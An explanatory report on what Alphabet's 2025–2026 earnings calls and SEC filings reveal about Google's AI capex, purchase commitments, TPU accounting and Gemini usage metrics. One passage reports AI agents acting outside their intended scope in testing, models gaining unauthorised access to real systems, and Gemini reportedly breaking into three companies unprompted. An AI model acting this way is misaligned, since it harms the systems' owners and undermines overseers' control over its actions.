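# Alphabet's earnings calls and filings as a source on Google's AI scale and spending

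## What Alphabet publishes each quarter and how far each document binds it

Alphabet Inc. is the American holding company that owns Google and several smaller ventures, such as the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998, and Alphabet became its parent in a 2015 reorganisation. Advertising on Google Search, YouTube and other sites still brings in most of Alphabet's revenue. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and sells AI tools and office software to businesses, supplied about a quarter of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing much faster than the rest of the company.

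Gemini is Google's main family of AI models and the name of the assistant app that runs on them. Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are AI chips that Google designs. Google uses them in its data centres, rents them out through Google Cloud and now also sells them as complete systems. It measures use of its models partly in tokens, the units of text, image, audio or video data that a model reads or produces.

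Because Alphabet's shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange, US law requires it to report regularly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It files a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of the year and a longer Form 10-K after the fourth. On each results day, it also publishes a short earnings release and holds a call on which executives read prepared remarks and then take analysts' questions. Much of what outsiders know about Google's AI spending comes from these documents. They contain its capital expenditure (capex), the cash it pays in a period for property and equipment, mostly servers, network equipment and data centres. They also include its guidance, meaning its public forecasts, and its revenue backlog, the value of signed customer contracts not yet recognised as revenue.

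| Document | When it appears | Outside check | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings release | Results day, before the call | None required | Furnished to the SEC on Form 8-K |
| Earnings call | Results day | None | Spoken; safe harbour for forecasts |
| CEO's remarks on Google's blog | Results day | None | Outside the SEC filings |
| Form 10-Q | After each of the first three quarters | Accountants' review, no audit | Filed; CEO and CFO certify it |
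| Form 10-K | Once a year | Audit of the financial statements | Filed; CEO and CFO certify it |

The general ban on securities fraud applies to all five.

### The results of 28 October 2026

Alphabet announces the date of its quarterly results two to four weeks ahead. In 2026 it gave notice on 8 January for 4 February, on 7 April for 29 April, and on 8 July for 22 July. Each time, it promised to post the release on its investor website before the call. The third-quarter results followed on 28 October.

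Revenue for July to September rose 25% from a year earlier to $127.58 billion, and operating income was $40.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Xinhua gave net income as $26.47 billion, while Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, put it at $26.17 billion. Both figures are correct, because the smaller one is what remained for common stockholders after dividends on the preferred shares Alphabet issued in June.

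Net income is not a good gauge of how the AI business is doing, because it includes changes in the value of Alphabet's stakes in other companies. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for April to June reports net income of $112.2 billion on operating income of $40.8 billion. In the next quarter, operating income barely changed, but net income fell by about 75%.

Alphabet sends the release to the SEC attached to a Form 8-K, the form for current events. In Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025) for the same quarter a year earlier, signed by the chief financial officer (CFO), Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet uses its usual wording: it is furnishing the release, which does not count as "filed" for the purposes of Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 18 allows investors to sue over a false or misleading statement in a filed document if they relied on it and traded at a price that it affected. Defendants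 are not liable if they prove that they acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false. Because Alphabet only furnishes the release, Section 18 does not apply to it. The release also does not become part of Alphabet's prospectuses unless Alphabet expressly refers to it there, so it avoids the stricter rules for newly issued securities, under which buyers can sue the issuer without proving intent.

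The general ban on fraud, in Section 10(b) of the same act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, applies whether a company files a statement, furnishes it or speaks it aloud. But it puts a heavier burden on investors who sue, because they have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misstated or concealed something material.

Alphabet offers the transcript of its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) only as a convenience to investors. The call opens with a legal notice from Jim Friedland, the head of investor relations, who tells listeners that some statements may be forward-looking, that actual results could differ materially, and that they should consult the 10-K and 10-Q, including the risk factors. He used almost the same words in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). The notice follows the safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which shields companies from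 private lawsuits over forecasts if they attach meaningful warnings. A speaker can meet that condition by directing the audience to a written document that contains the warnings, so the risk factors in the filings help protect Alphabet from such lawsuits over forecasts made on the call.

The safe harbour covers only statements about the future. It will normally protect Alphabet if Ashkenazi's forecast of next year's capex turns out to be wrong, but it will not protect the company if the chief executive (CEO), Sundar Pichai, gives a false count of the tokens that Google's models process today.

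Huamani reported that Ashkenazi told investors on 28 October that capex would "increase significantly" in 2027 and that she would explain further on the fourth-quarter call. This guidance binds Alphabet only weakly, because it contains no number, it falls under the safe harbour, and Alphabet disclaims any duty to update forecasts unless the law requires it.

Google also posts Pichai's part of the call on its company blog. It labelled the February 2026 post, *Q4 earnings call*, a transcript, but labelled the April post, *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), and the July post "edited transcript". The blog version is therefore convenient for finding a usage figure but unsafe for exact wording. It also omits Ashkenazi's remarks on costs and the analysts' questions, which are in the full transcript and the YouTube recording.

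Alphabet's July 10-Q lists the blog, a Google account on X and its executives' accounts on X and LinkedIn as places where investors may find material news. US rules forbid companies from giving such news to selected investors first, and since 2013 the SEC has accepted social media as a public channel if the company has told investors where to look. But Alphabet also says in the same passage that it does not incorporate anything on those channels into the 10-Q or any other SEC filing. A usage figure that Pichai posts on X is therefore not part of the report he certifies, even though it may well move the share price.

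### Form 10-Q and Form 10-K

Alphabet also dated its third-quarter 10-Q 28 October, so the full report came out on the same day as the summary. Ashkenazi and the corporate controller, Marsida Saraci, signed it, and its financial statements are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). SEC rules require an independent accounting firm to review quarterly statements, but in a review the firm mainly questions management and checks for implausible changes in the figures. An auditor would also test the underlying records.

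Pichai and Ashkenazi each certify the 10-Q twice, though Pichai does not sign the report itself. In the certification under Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, they state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. Alphabet files this certification but only furnishes the one under Section 906, even though that section sets criminal penalties for an executive who knowingly certifies a false report.

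The difference between the release and the 10-Q is smaller than the words "furnished" and "filed" suggest. An SEC rule exempts the financial information in Part I of a 10-Q from Section 18, so that section applies mainly to Part II, which contains the risk factors and legal proceedings. The 10-Q adds the personal certification and notes that explain how Alphabet arrived at its figures, and it becomes part of Alphabet's prospectuses. Its role in the prospectuses matters more in 2026 because Alphabet set up a programme in June to sell up to $40 billion of new shares and has also borrowed heavily.

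Alphabet files a 10-K instead of a 10-Q after the fourth quarter, and the one for 2026 is due in early 2027. The 10-K is the only document in the cycle with audited accounts. The risk factors in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026), which covers 2025, run to about fourteen pages, and each later 10-Q contains only the material changes to them. The auditors give an opinion on the financial statements and the controls over financial reporting, but not on token counts or user numbers, so those figures remain Alphabet's own claims wherever it publishes them.

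### What a reader of the release misses

The October release didn't include figures for paid clicks, which are clicks on ads on Search and Google's other properties. Rijo found in the 10-Q that paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price per click rose 4%. Multiplied together, these increases account for the 12% growth in search revenue reported in the release.

Paid clicks rose 11% over the first nine months of 2026, which implies growth of roughly 12 to 13% in the first half and a marked slowdown in the third quarter. On the same day, Pichai said that search queries were growing faster than at any time in five years, and credited Google's AI investments. Both can be true, since people may ask more questions without clicking on more ads. But a reader of only the release and Pichai's comments would have learned that AI was increasing the use of Search, and not that growth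 in the clicks that generate Search revenue had slowed.

Purchase commitments, the amounts Alphabet is contractually bound to pay suppliers in future, including minimum cancellation fees, are a second case. Ashkenazi spoke on the call of obligations above $1 trillion, according to Novinky's *Výsledky Alphabet odhalily rizika spojená s investicemi do AI* (2026), a Czech report on a Bloomberg analysis, so listeners would have known the rough total. The 10-Q separates purchase commitments from leases that have not yet begun. It also gives a figure for backstops, which are promises to cover another company's obligations, such as data centre rent, if that company defaults.

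The release also left out changes to the risk factors, the explanations behind each line of revenue, and the updated account of legal proceedings. In the filing, Rijo found a $5.2 billion payment of a European fine over Android and a $1.0 billion charge for two newer fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

### The same investments on the call and in the filing

On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* on 22 July, Pichai (2026) told investors that Alphabet's AI investments "are redefining what's possible across every part of our business". He added that Google still lacked the computing power to meet demand, and called this "a sign of momentum and rapid adoption".

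In its 10-Q of the same day, Alphabet warned that its investments, including those in AI infrastructure and TPUs, "may not result in an adequate return of capital". It also warned that supplying TPU systems to customers might raise its costs and complicate its operations. It had signed large, long-term contracts, including backstops for other companies' data centres. If Alphabet, its customers or its suppliers failed to meet their obligations, or if the industry had difficulties, it might be left with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy" and customers who did not pay.

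The two accounts do not contradict each other, because Pichai was describing a shortage in the summer of 2026, while the filing concerns what could happen over multi-year contracts. A company that builds as fast as it can to relieve a shortage is also most exposed if demand later falls. Alphabet warns that it could have excess capacity but does not say that it expects to.

Neither text is a neutral estimate. Pichai's remarks are meant to persuade, and a phrase such as "redefining what's possible" carries little legal risk, because US courts rarely hold a company liable for optimism too vague to prove false. Alphabet's lawyers, by contrast, have an incentive to list every plausible misfortune, because each one strengthens the safe harbour. They attach no probability to any of them, and a risk factor that has stood unchanged for years is weak evidence of what management currently believes.

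Changes to the warnings are more informative. torre.news' *Alphabet calls out new AI-related risks* (2026) reported in February that the latest annual report included new warnings about AI, including its possible effect on advertising. By July, Alphabet had added warnings about TPU sales, backstops and the risk that it might struggle to raise money on good terms. Each addition followed something Alphabet had begun to do.

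In its October 10-Q, Alphabet gave a more unusual warning that Google's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked them to do, as Rijo reported. The July list of changes did not mention this. Herrera (2026), in *Apple warns rogue AI agents could ‘conceal’ and ‘manipulate,’ causing unintended consequences*, quoted a recent filing in which Alphabet said that agents had acted outside their intended scope and that such behaviour might eventually cause "severe or catastrophic security and societal incidents" or harm human rights.

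Half of that warning is an ordinary risk factor, which describes a serious possibility without saying how likely it is. The other half is a statement about the past, and the law gives Alphabet a reason to be candid there, because a company can mislead investors by presenting as hypothetical a risk that has already come about. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a shareholder suit over two of Alphabet's quarterly reports from 2018. Both reports said that its risk factors had not materially changed, although Alphabet had already discovered a flaw that left private data on its Google+ social network open to outside developers. Alphabet settled the case in 2024 for $350 million.

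By comparison, Apple's annual report, published on 3 November, warned that agents "may behave in unintended or unpredictable ways", which makes no claim about anything that has happened. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further than Apple or Alphabet. In its share prospectus, Herrera found incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In September, Terzo (2026) reported in *Google Says Gemini Hacked 3 Companies on Its Own* that Gemini had broken into three companies unprompted and then stopped itself, which Google presented as a success for safety. Alphabet's warning, as Herrera quotes it, mentions no particular incident, so it is unclear whether Alphabet had this one in mind.

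## Capital spending, data centres and TPUs

Alphabet's warnings about excess capacity concern data centres and their servers, which account for most of its capital spending. A single equipment purchase appears in the accounts several times, on different dates and under different names, so figures for Google's AI spending that seem to conflict often cover the same purchases at different stages.

### From order to depreciation

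The table lists the stages Google goes through when it buys a rack of TPUs for one of its own data centres. The figures are company-wide totals from Alphabet's 10-Q for June 2026, except the forecast, which Ashkenazi gave on the July call.

| Stage | Where it appears | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Guidance on the earnings call | $195–205 billion for 2026 |
| Signed order | Purchase commitments, off the balance sheet | $811.0 billion |
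| Delivery before payment | Assets, with a matching debt to suppliers | $29.1 billion |
| Payment | Capex, in the cash flow statement | $80.6 billion in six months |
| Construction and installation | Assets not yet in service | $122.8 billion |
| Use | Property and equipment in service | $304.3 billion at original cost |
| Ageing | Depreciation, an expense that lowers profit | $13.6 billion in six months |

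These amounts overlap. A server that Alphabet has received but not yet paid for or switched on is counted in both the $29.1 billion and the $122.8 billion.

Alphabet records capex when it pays for equipment, so the figure lags behind deliveries. Capex about doubled, from $39.6 billion in the first half of 2025 to $80.6 billion in the first half of 2026, but unpaid bills for property and equipment grew faster, from $10.6 billion to $29.1 billion. The part of those bills that Alphabet lists as accrued purchases rose by $7.3 billion in the first six months of 2026. Capex for the period was therefore several billion dollars lower than the value of what suppliers delivered.

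Assets not yet in service are buildings and equipment that Alphabet owns but cannot yet use, such as half-built data centres and servers awaiting installation. They grew from $78.6 billion to $122.8 billion in six months, and from 32% to 38% of the net value of its property and equipment. Alphabet says only that they may take from months to years to enter service. So a doubling of capex does not mean that Google's usable computing power doubled in the same period.

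Depreciation, the share of an asset's cost that a company counts as an expense each year, starts only when the asset is ready for use. It rose 43% in the first half, while capex rose 103%. The dollar gap between them was wider by the third quarter, for which Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, gives capex of $51.4 billion and depreciation of $8.4 billion, a ratio of six to one. Alphabet also postpones some of its interest expense. In the first half, it added $628 million of interest to the cost of assets under construction, which it will expense over the life of those assets.

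### How long a server lasts

The depreciation on a given amount of capex depends on what Alphabet buys and how long it expects to use it. For example, a hypothetical $100 billion of capex could include $60 billion of servers that last six years and $40 billion of buildings that last 25. If Alphabet spreads the cost evenly, annual depreciation is $10 billion for the servers and $1.6 billion for the buildings, or $11.6 billion in total. If the servers last four years instead, the total rises to $16.6 billion. Annual profit before tax is then $5 billion lower for the first four years, although the cash spent is the same.

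The 60% is close to the actual share of servers and network equipment in the technical infrastructure that Alphabet has in service. Alphabet has also used both four and six years as the estimated useful life of its servers, switching from four to six in January 2023. Together with a smaller change for network equipment, the switch cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming too long a life for AI hardware. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, had said that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use. This is good evidence that the chips physically last, but weaker evidence about their value, because companies will use almost any working chip during a shortage. Alphabet acknowledged in its July risk factors that advances in technology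 or changes in its network plans could alter how long it expects to benefit from its equipment.

If the $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service had the same mix as those already in use, the same arithmetic suggests they would eventually add roughly $14 billion a year to depreciation, or about $20 billion if Alphabet depreciated its servers over four years. The real figure could be lower, because unfinished data centres may include a larger share of land and buildings, and companies don't depreciate land.

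### Guidance against outcome

Alphabet gives its numerical forecasts on its earnings calls. In its July 10-Q, it said only that investment in technical infrastructure would "significantly increase" in 2026, without giving a range.

| Results published | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | About $75 billion | None | None |
| April 2025 | About $75 billion | None | None |
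| July 2025 | About $85 billion | Further increase | None |
| October 2025 | $91–93 billion | Significant increase | None |
| February 2026 | Outcome: $91.4 billion | $175–185 billion | None |
| April 2026 | – | $180–190 billion | Significant increase |
| July 2026 | – | $195–205 billion | Significant increase |
| October 2026 | – | $195–205 billion | Significant increase |

东方财富网's *Alphabet上调全年资本开支预期* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reports the July revision and says Ashkenazi still expected a large rise in 2027. 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, gives the October range and attributes to Alphabet a forecast of more than $300 billion for 2027. Ashkenazi's guidance for 2027 contained no number, so the $300 billion should not count as guidance.

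Alphabet spent 22% more in 2025 than it first forecast, and it has since raised both ends of its 2026 forecast range by $20 billion. It did not lower a forecast in either year. Two years are a short record, but they suggest that Alphabet's first forecast for a year is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

The range stayed the same in October, but it implied a sharp acceleration in spending. Alphabet had spent $132.0 billion by the end of September, so it needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, as Rijo calculated. That is 23% to 42% more than in the third quarter, which Gerut (2026) described as a record in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. The largest quarter-on-quarter rise over the previous year was 28%, so the bottom of the range looks attainable, but the top would take an unusually large increase. Narrowly missing the range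 in either direction would mean little, because Alphabet could do so by paying some suppliers a few weeks earlier or later.

### Commitments beyond capex

Alphabet's contracts for the years ahead are several times larger than its annual capex, and they grew quickly over the summer of 2026.

| Obligation | End of June 2026 | End of September 2026 | Relation to capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | $811.0 billion | $924.4 billion | Much of it is future capex |
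| Leases not yet begun | $85.2 billion | $130.5 billion | Outside capex |
| Backstops | $51.4 billion | $98.5 billion | Outside capex; due only after a default |

The September figures are from the 10-Q, as Rijo reported them. Alphabet's payments for servers under purchase commitments become capex and are already included in the forecast for the year they are made, so adding the commitments to forecast capex would count the same servers twice. Not all of the $924.4 billion will become capex, because the total also includes running costs such as electricity contracts, video rights and parts for TPU systems that Alphabet will sell.

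In June, $200.7 billion of the commitments were short-term, which normally means due within a year. Alphabet expected to fulfil its long-term supply agreements by 2030, while some energy contracts run until 2054. A separate note in the same 10-Q gives $707.0 billion for contracts with more than a year left. That appears to be part of the $811.0 billion, so adding it would probably also count the same commitments twice. The total excludes electricity contracts without a fixed minimum, so it doesn't cover everything Alphabet will have to buy.

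Alphabet leases some finished data centres instead of building its own, in some cases for as long as 26 years, and fills them with its own servers. Rent under an operating lease reduces operating cash flow. Accountants treat a finance lease more like a purchase on credit, so the building is added to Alphabet's property and repayments of the debt appear under financing cash flow. Neither kind of payment counts as capex. An analyst who wants to know how much data-centre space Google will control should therefore count leases as well as capex, though $130.5 billion spread over decades is not comparable with one year's spending. In June, Alphabet also signed a short-term lease worth about $5.8 billion, which it reported separately from the $85.2 billion.

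Alphabet's backstops give lenders assurance about the rent, which helps developers borrow to build data centres for other companies. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet may take over the lease, sublet the building or, under certain conditions, pay a fee to end its obligation. The June total consisted of $43.8 billion for data centres, up from $16.9 billion six months earlier, and $7.6 billion for power equipment. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the 2025 accounts, lists $5.7 billion for power equipment at the end of that year.

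These are maximum losses. Alphabet valued its liability for the $43.8 billion at $815 million, which implies that it considers large payouts unlikely. That estimate depends on Alphabet's assumptions about default. If demand for AI computing fell, the defaults might happen at the same time, when Alphabet had least use for the buildings. In June it had also agreed to provide another $24.1 billion of backstops once the terms were final. If it completed them by September, they would account for about half of the third-quarter increase.

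Rijo puts Alphabet's total commitments at $1.08 trillion, but the three components he lists add up to $1.153 trillion. Without the backstops, the purchase commitments and leases come to $1.055 trillion, which doesn't match either. The separate amounts are safer to quote than the total. Any such sum also combines firm orders, rent over decades, and payments that Alphabet may never have to make.

### Free cash flow and new money

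Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capex. Alphabet's was about minus $5.8 billion in the second quarter. The company also raised its capex forecast that quarter (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). In the third quarter, free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, the second negative result in a row, though 凤凰网's headline called it the first.

Lower operating cash flow also contributed to the negative free cash flow. It fell 13% from a year earlier to $42.3 billion, although operating income rose 30%. Rijo traced most of the fall to working capital, the money tied up in things like unpaid customer bills and inventory. The European Android fine, which Alphabet paid in July, also accounts for $5.2 billion. Without it, free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion.

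Alphabet's free cash flow was positive over the 12 months to September 2026, at $19.7 billion, but only because of a strong fourth quarter in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was minus $4.8 billion. Even if capital spending is at the bottom of Alphabet's forecast range, the company will need about $68 billion of operating cash flow in the fourth quarter for its full-year free cash flow to be positive.

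Alphabet has raised enough new money to cover the gap many times over. In the first half of 2026 it raised $56.2 billion of debt, including sterling notes that mature in 2126, and sold $30.5 billion of common stock, a third of it to an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway. It raised another $19.1 billion from preferred shares that will convert into common stock in 2029. In the third quarter it raised a further $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from shares. It bought back no stock in those nine months, after spending $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025.

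The total, about $147 billion, is larger than capex for the same nine months, but Alphabet did not spend it all on data centres. In the first half, it paid $33.7 billion for acquisitions, mainly the security company Wiz, and $22.1 billion for stakes in private companies. Its cash and marketable securities also grew, to $242.5 billion in June, though $80.0 billion of that was shares in the rocket company SpaceX that it could not yet freely sell.

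### TPUs for use and TPUs for sale

The accounting for a TPU depends on who will own it. If Google keeps the chip, for its own models or to rent out through Google Cloud, it records the cost as capex and then depreciates it. If Google intends to sell the chip as part of a complete system, it records the cost as inventory. Google's payment for the chip then reduces operating cash flow, and the cost becomes an expense on the income statement when the customer takes control of the hardware. Capex therefore excludes the TPUs that Google sells, while free cash flow reflects the cost of both kinds.

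Inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in the first half of 2026 and reached $13.3 billion in September. Alphabet does not give the TPU share of inventory, which also includes Pixel phones and other devices, but the timing suggests that TPUs are the main cause of the increase. Alphabet began to record revenue from TPU systems in the second quarter, under "a limited number of agreements", and expected most of that revenue to come in 2027. In the first nine months, the increase in inventory used $11.0 billion of cash, only about 8% of what Alphabet spent on property and equipment.

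The June 10-Q does not state how many TPUs Google has or give its data-centre capacity in gigawatts, the unit of electrical power the industry usually uses to measure large AI sites. Google has given such numbers only for particular deals. In October 2025, for example, Google and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs.

Broadcom, the American chip company that helps Google develop TPUs and supplies them, has been more specific. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU systems from the company. In an SEC filing in April 2026, Broadcom disclosed an agreement to develop and supply TPUs for Google, and another to supply parts for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. It also said that, from 2027, Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom.

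Those statements help show how large the TPU business is becoming, but they cover one customer and mostly future deliveries, so they don't provide the total for Google that is missing from Alphabet's accounts. Systems that Broadcom sells directly to Anthropic may never appear in Alphabet's capex or inventory. An estimate based on capex alone could therefore miss some chips, while adding Broadcom's gigawatts to it could count others twice.

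### What Alphabet does not separate

Alphabet does not divide capex between AI and other uses. Offices are a minor part of it, since technical infrastructure in service grew by $43.5 billion at original cost in the first half and office space by $2.3 billion. But the same data centres serve Search, YouTube, Gmail and Google Cloud's customers, and are used to train Gemini. Alphabet doesn't split its property by business either, because Pichai does not use asset data to judge the segments. Calling all capex "AI spending" therefore overstates the AI part by an unknown amount, though AI is the main reason Alphabet gives for the increase. Alphabet does split its property by location, and the United States accounted for 84% of the growth in property and leased assets in the first half.

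The cost of developing general AI models is somewhat easier to find, because Alphabet records much of it under "Alphabet-level activities", the costs it does not assign to Google Services, Google Cloud or its smaller ventures. These lowered operating income by $11.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $6.4 billion a year earlier. Alphabet attributes them mainly to shared AI research and development, including researchers' pay and the use of data centres.

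That $11.2 billion is not a budget for Gemini, because it also includes philanthropy, some finance and legal costs, certain fines and severance pay, while AI work for a particular product can fall under that product's segment. Adding it to capex to get a total for AI would count some spending twice, because the charge for using data centres includes depreciation on servers that Alphabet counted as capex when it paid for them. Starting with its annual report for 2027, a new accounting standard will require Alphabet to break down its main expense lines into items such as pay and depreciation, but not to separate AI from other work.

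## Gemini users, tokens and Cloud contracts

Alphabet's accounts show how much it spends on data centres, but not how much people use the AI models that run in them. To measure usage, outsiders rely on the token and user counts that Google chooses to publish. The accounts are more informative about future sales, because Alphabet reports its revenue backlog in the notes to its financial statements.

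### Two token counts

Google has published two token counts that are easy to confuse. The all-product token count is the number of tokens Google's models process in a month across all its products and interfaces, including Search and the Gemini app. The API token rate is the number processed per minute through its model APIs only, which developers and companies use to access Google's models in their own software.

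| Published | All-product count, per month | API token rate, per minute | API rate over a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | – | – |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | – | – |
| October 2025 | Over 1.3 quadrillion | 7 billion | 302 trillion |
| February 2026 | – | Over 10 billion | 432 trillion |
| April 2026 | – | Over 16 billion | 691 trillion |
| July 2026 | – | About 22 billion | 950 trillion |
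| October 2026 | – | Nearly 32 billion | 1.38 quadrillion |

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. The May 2025 figure comes from Google's developer conference. Pichai (2025) gave the other two all-product counts and the first API rate in the table in his October 2025 remarks. His remarks for the next three quarters contain no all-product count. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) includes a table of usage figures that has only the API rate for October 2026. Google may have published a later all-product count outside its earnings results, as it did in May 2025.

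Seven billion API tokens a minute is about 302 trillion in a 30-day month. That was 23% of the all-product count in October 2025, and the rest presumably came from Google's own products. The split is approximate because Google does not specify whether the API rate is an average or a peak.

By October 2026 the API rate had reached almost 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, slightly more than the count for all products a year earlier. A chart that joined the two series would show growth of about 6% over that year, although API use had more than quadrupled.

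Rounding also distorts growth rates. An increase from 22 billion to 32 billion is 45%, but Rijo found 40% in Alphabet's October presentation, so the July rate was probably closer to 23 billion.

The API rate covers only Google's own models. It excludes other companies' models that customers use through Google Cloud, such as Anthropic's Claude, and any model a customer runs on rented TPUs. The rate would therefore not include Anthropic's use of Google's chips, even if Anthropic were one of their largest users.

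### Why tokens measure neither computing nor value

A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter for each token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total.

A hypothetical model with 5 billion active parameters needs about 10 billion operations per token, and one with 100 billion needs about 200 billion. At October's API rate, processing a month of tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations with the smaller model and 2.8 × 10²⁶ with the larger, or twenty times as much computing for the same number of tokens.

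Google does not publish the sizes of its Gemini models or each model's share of the tokens. In July 2026 Pichai described strong demand for the cheaper Flash models, so small models may account for much of the token total. If customers moved from Flash to a larger model, Google could need far more computing power even if they used tokens through the API at the same rate.

The cost of a token varies even within a single model. The model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it generates its answer one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently. Developers therefore usually pay several times as much for output as for input. A company that uses Gemini to read long contracts and give one-word answers can use a large number of tokens quite cheaply.

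Many newer models also produce long chains of reasoning, mostly hidden from the user, before they answer. If a new version reasons for five times as long, the token count can rise sharply without anyone asking more questions, and the extra tokens are worth paying for only if the answers improve.

Caching reduces the computing needed per token. An AI agent may need the same instructions and documents at every step of a task, and the system can process them once, store the results and reuse them. If Google counts those tokens each time, the total includes many that took little new computing. The count also depends on what people upload, since each minute of video can add thousands of tokens. Pichai does not explain in his remarks how Google treats cached tokens, hidden reasoning or media.

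The all-product count has another weakness as a measure of demand because it includes features that run automatically. For example, Google shows AI Overviews, which are summaries, above ordinary search results whether or not the user wanted one. The API rate is closer to commercial demand because a developer chooses to send each request, though Google lets developers make some requests for free.

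Costs per token also change quickly. In February 2026 Google reported that it had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025. It did not define the unit, but a cut of that size lets a company serve about four and a half times as much for the same money. A rise in tokens is therefore poor evidence of how much Google needs to spend on new servers.

### Gemini app and AI Mode users

Monthly active users are people, or more likely accounts, that Google counts at least once in a month. The Gemini app had over 650 million in October 2025, over 750 million in February 2026 and 950 million in July. In its October 2026 release, Alphabet wrote only that the app had reached "one billion users", without specifying monthly active users as it had in July. Rijo found that the earnings presentation lists more than a billion monthly active users, so the October figure belongs in the same series.

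The app's growth slowed from about 100 million monthly users a quarter between October 2025 and July 2026 to about 50 million in the next three months, or somewhat more if "1B+" stands for a larger number. Outside data suggest that Gemini was still gaining on its competitors earlier in the year. Rijo reported that the research firm Comscore put Gemini's share of prompts to seven AI assistants in the United States at 30% in June, up from 17% in January, while ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or the margins of error.

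A monthly count treats someone who tries the app once the same as someone who works with it all day. In July, Pichai said daily users had tripled in a year but did not give the number. Monthly users had roughly doubled over the same period, from a little over 450 million, so the typical user was probably opening the app more often. As of October, Alphabet's results documents had not included figures for daily use, paid AI subscribers or revenue from the app.

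Alphabet does not publish its rules for counting Gemini users. The investor glossary in its *FAQs and General Information* defines capex and revenue backlog, and explains that YouTube Music and Premium subscribers include people on free trials and up to five extra members of a family plan. The YouTube TV count excludes both trials and other household members. The glossary has no entry for a Gemini user or a token, so it is unclear whether one person with a work account and a private account counts twice, or whether opening Gemini by accident on an Android phone is enough to be counted. 9to5Google (2025) took the October 2025 figure to cover only the standalone app, on phones and the web, and to exclude Gemini features in other products, which is the natural reading but still the outlet's inference.

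AI Mode, a version of Google Search that answers in conversation, has a separate user count. 9to5Google reported that it had over 100 million monthly users in July 2025 and 75 million daily users that October. The daily figure is smaller but probably reflects much heavier use, because most monthly users of a service don't open it every day. In July 2026 Pichai returned to a monthly figure and reported more than 1 billion users.

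Part of that tenfold rise came from Google extending AI Mode to many more countries and languages in late 2025. Google has also merged AI Mode and AI Overviews into a single search experience, so someone who asks a follow-up question under an automatic summary may now count as an AI Mode user without choosing AI Mode. Many people also use both AI Mode and the Gemini app, so adding the two counts would not give the number of people who use Google's AI.

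### Measures that change from quarter to quarter

Several of the figures in Pichai's remarks appear for a few quarters and then change or disappear.

| Measure | October 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-product tokens | Over 1.3 quadrillion a month | – | – | – |
| Gemini app, monthly users | Over 650 million | Over 750 million | – | 950 million |
| Gemini Enterprise | 2 million subscribers | Over 8 million paid seats | Paid monthly users up 40% in a quarter | Nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 |
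| Revenue growth, products built on Google's generative AI models | Over 200% | Nearly 400% | Nearly 800% | – |
| Paid consumer subscriptions | Over 300 million | Over 325 million | 350 million | – |

Google used four different measures of Gemini Enterprise, its AI platform for businesses, in four quarters. Outsiders cannot tell from them how many people used the product in July. An employer may buy a paid seat for an employee who never logs in, and a Fortune 100 company presumably counts as a user whether ten of its staff have access or ten thousand. The 40% growth figure from April is for paid monthly users, whose number Google did not give. Google launched the product in October 2025, and companies normally count sign-ups first and active use later.

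In February, Google reported that nearly 350 customers had each processed more than 100 billion tokens in December alone. In July, Pichai said that more than 2,000 had each done so over the previous 12 months. These figures do not show a sixfold increase, because customers could qualify for the July figure with an average of only a twelfth of the monthly usage. The number of customers that had processed about a trillion tokens in a year is a better guide to growth. It rose from nearly 150 in October 2025 to 330 in April and nearly 500 in July.

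Google had a good reason to switch from reporting all-product tokens to API tokens, because investors care more about use that customers pay for than about automatic summaries. The switch also let Google report faster growth. The all-product count doubled between May and July 2025 but grew by only a third in the next three months, while the API rate rose by over 40% in the quarter after Google introduced it, though from a much smaller base. Pichai did not explain the change in his remarks, and the figures are consistent with either motive.

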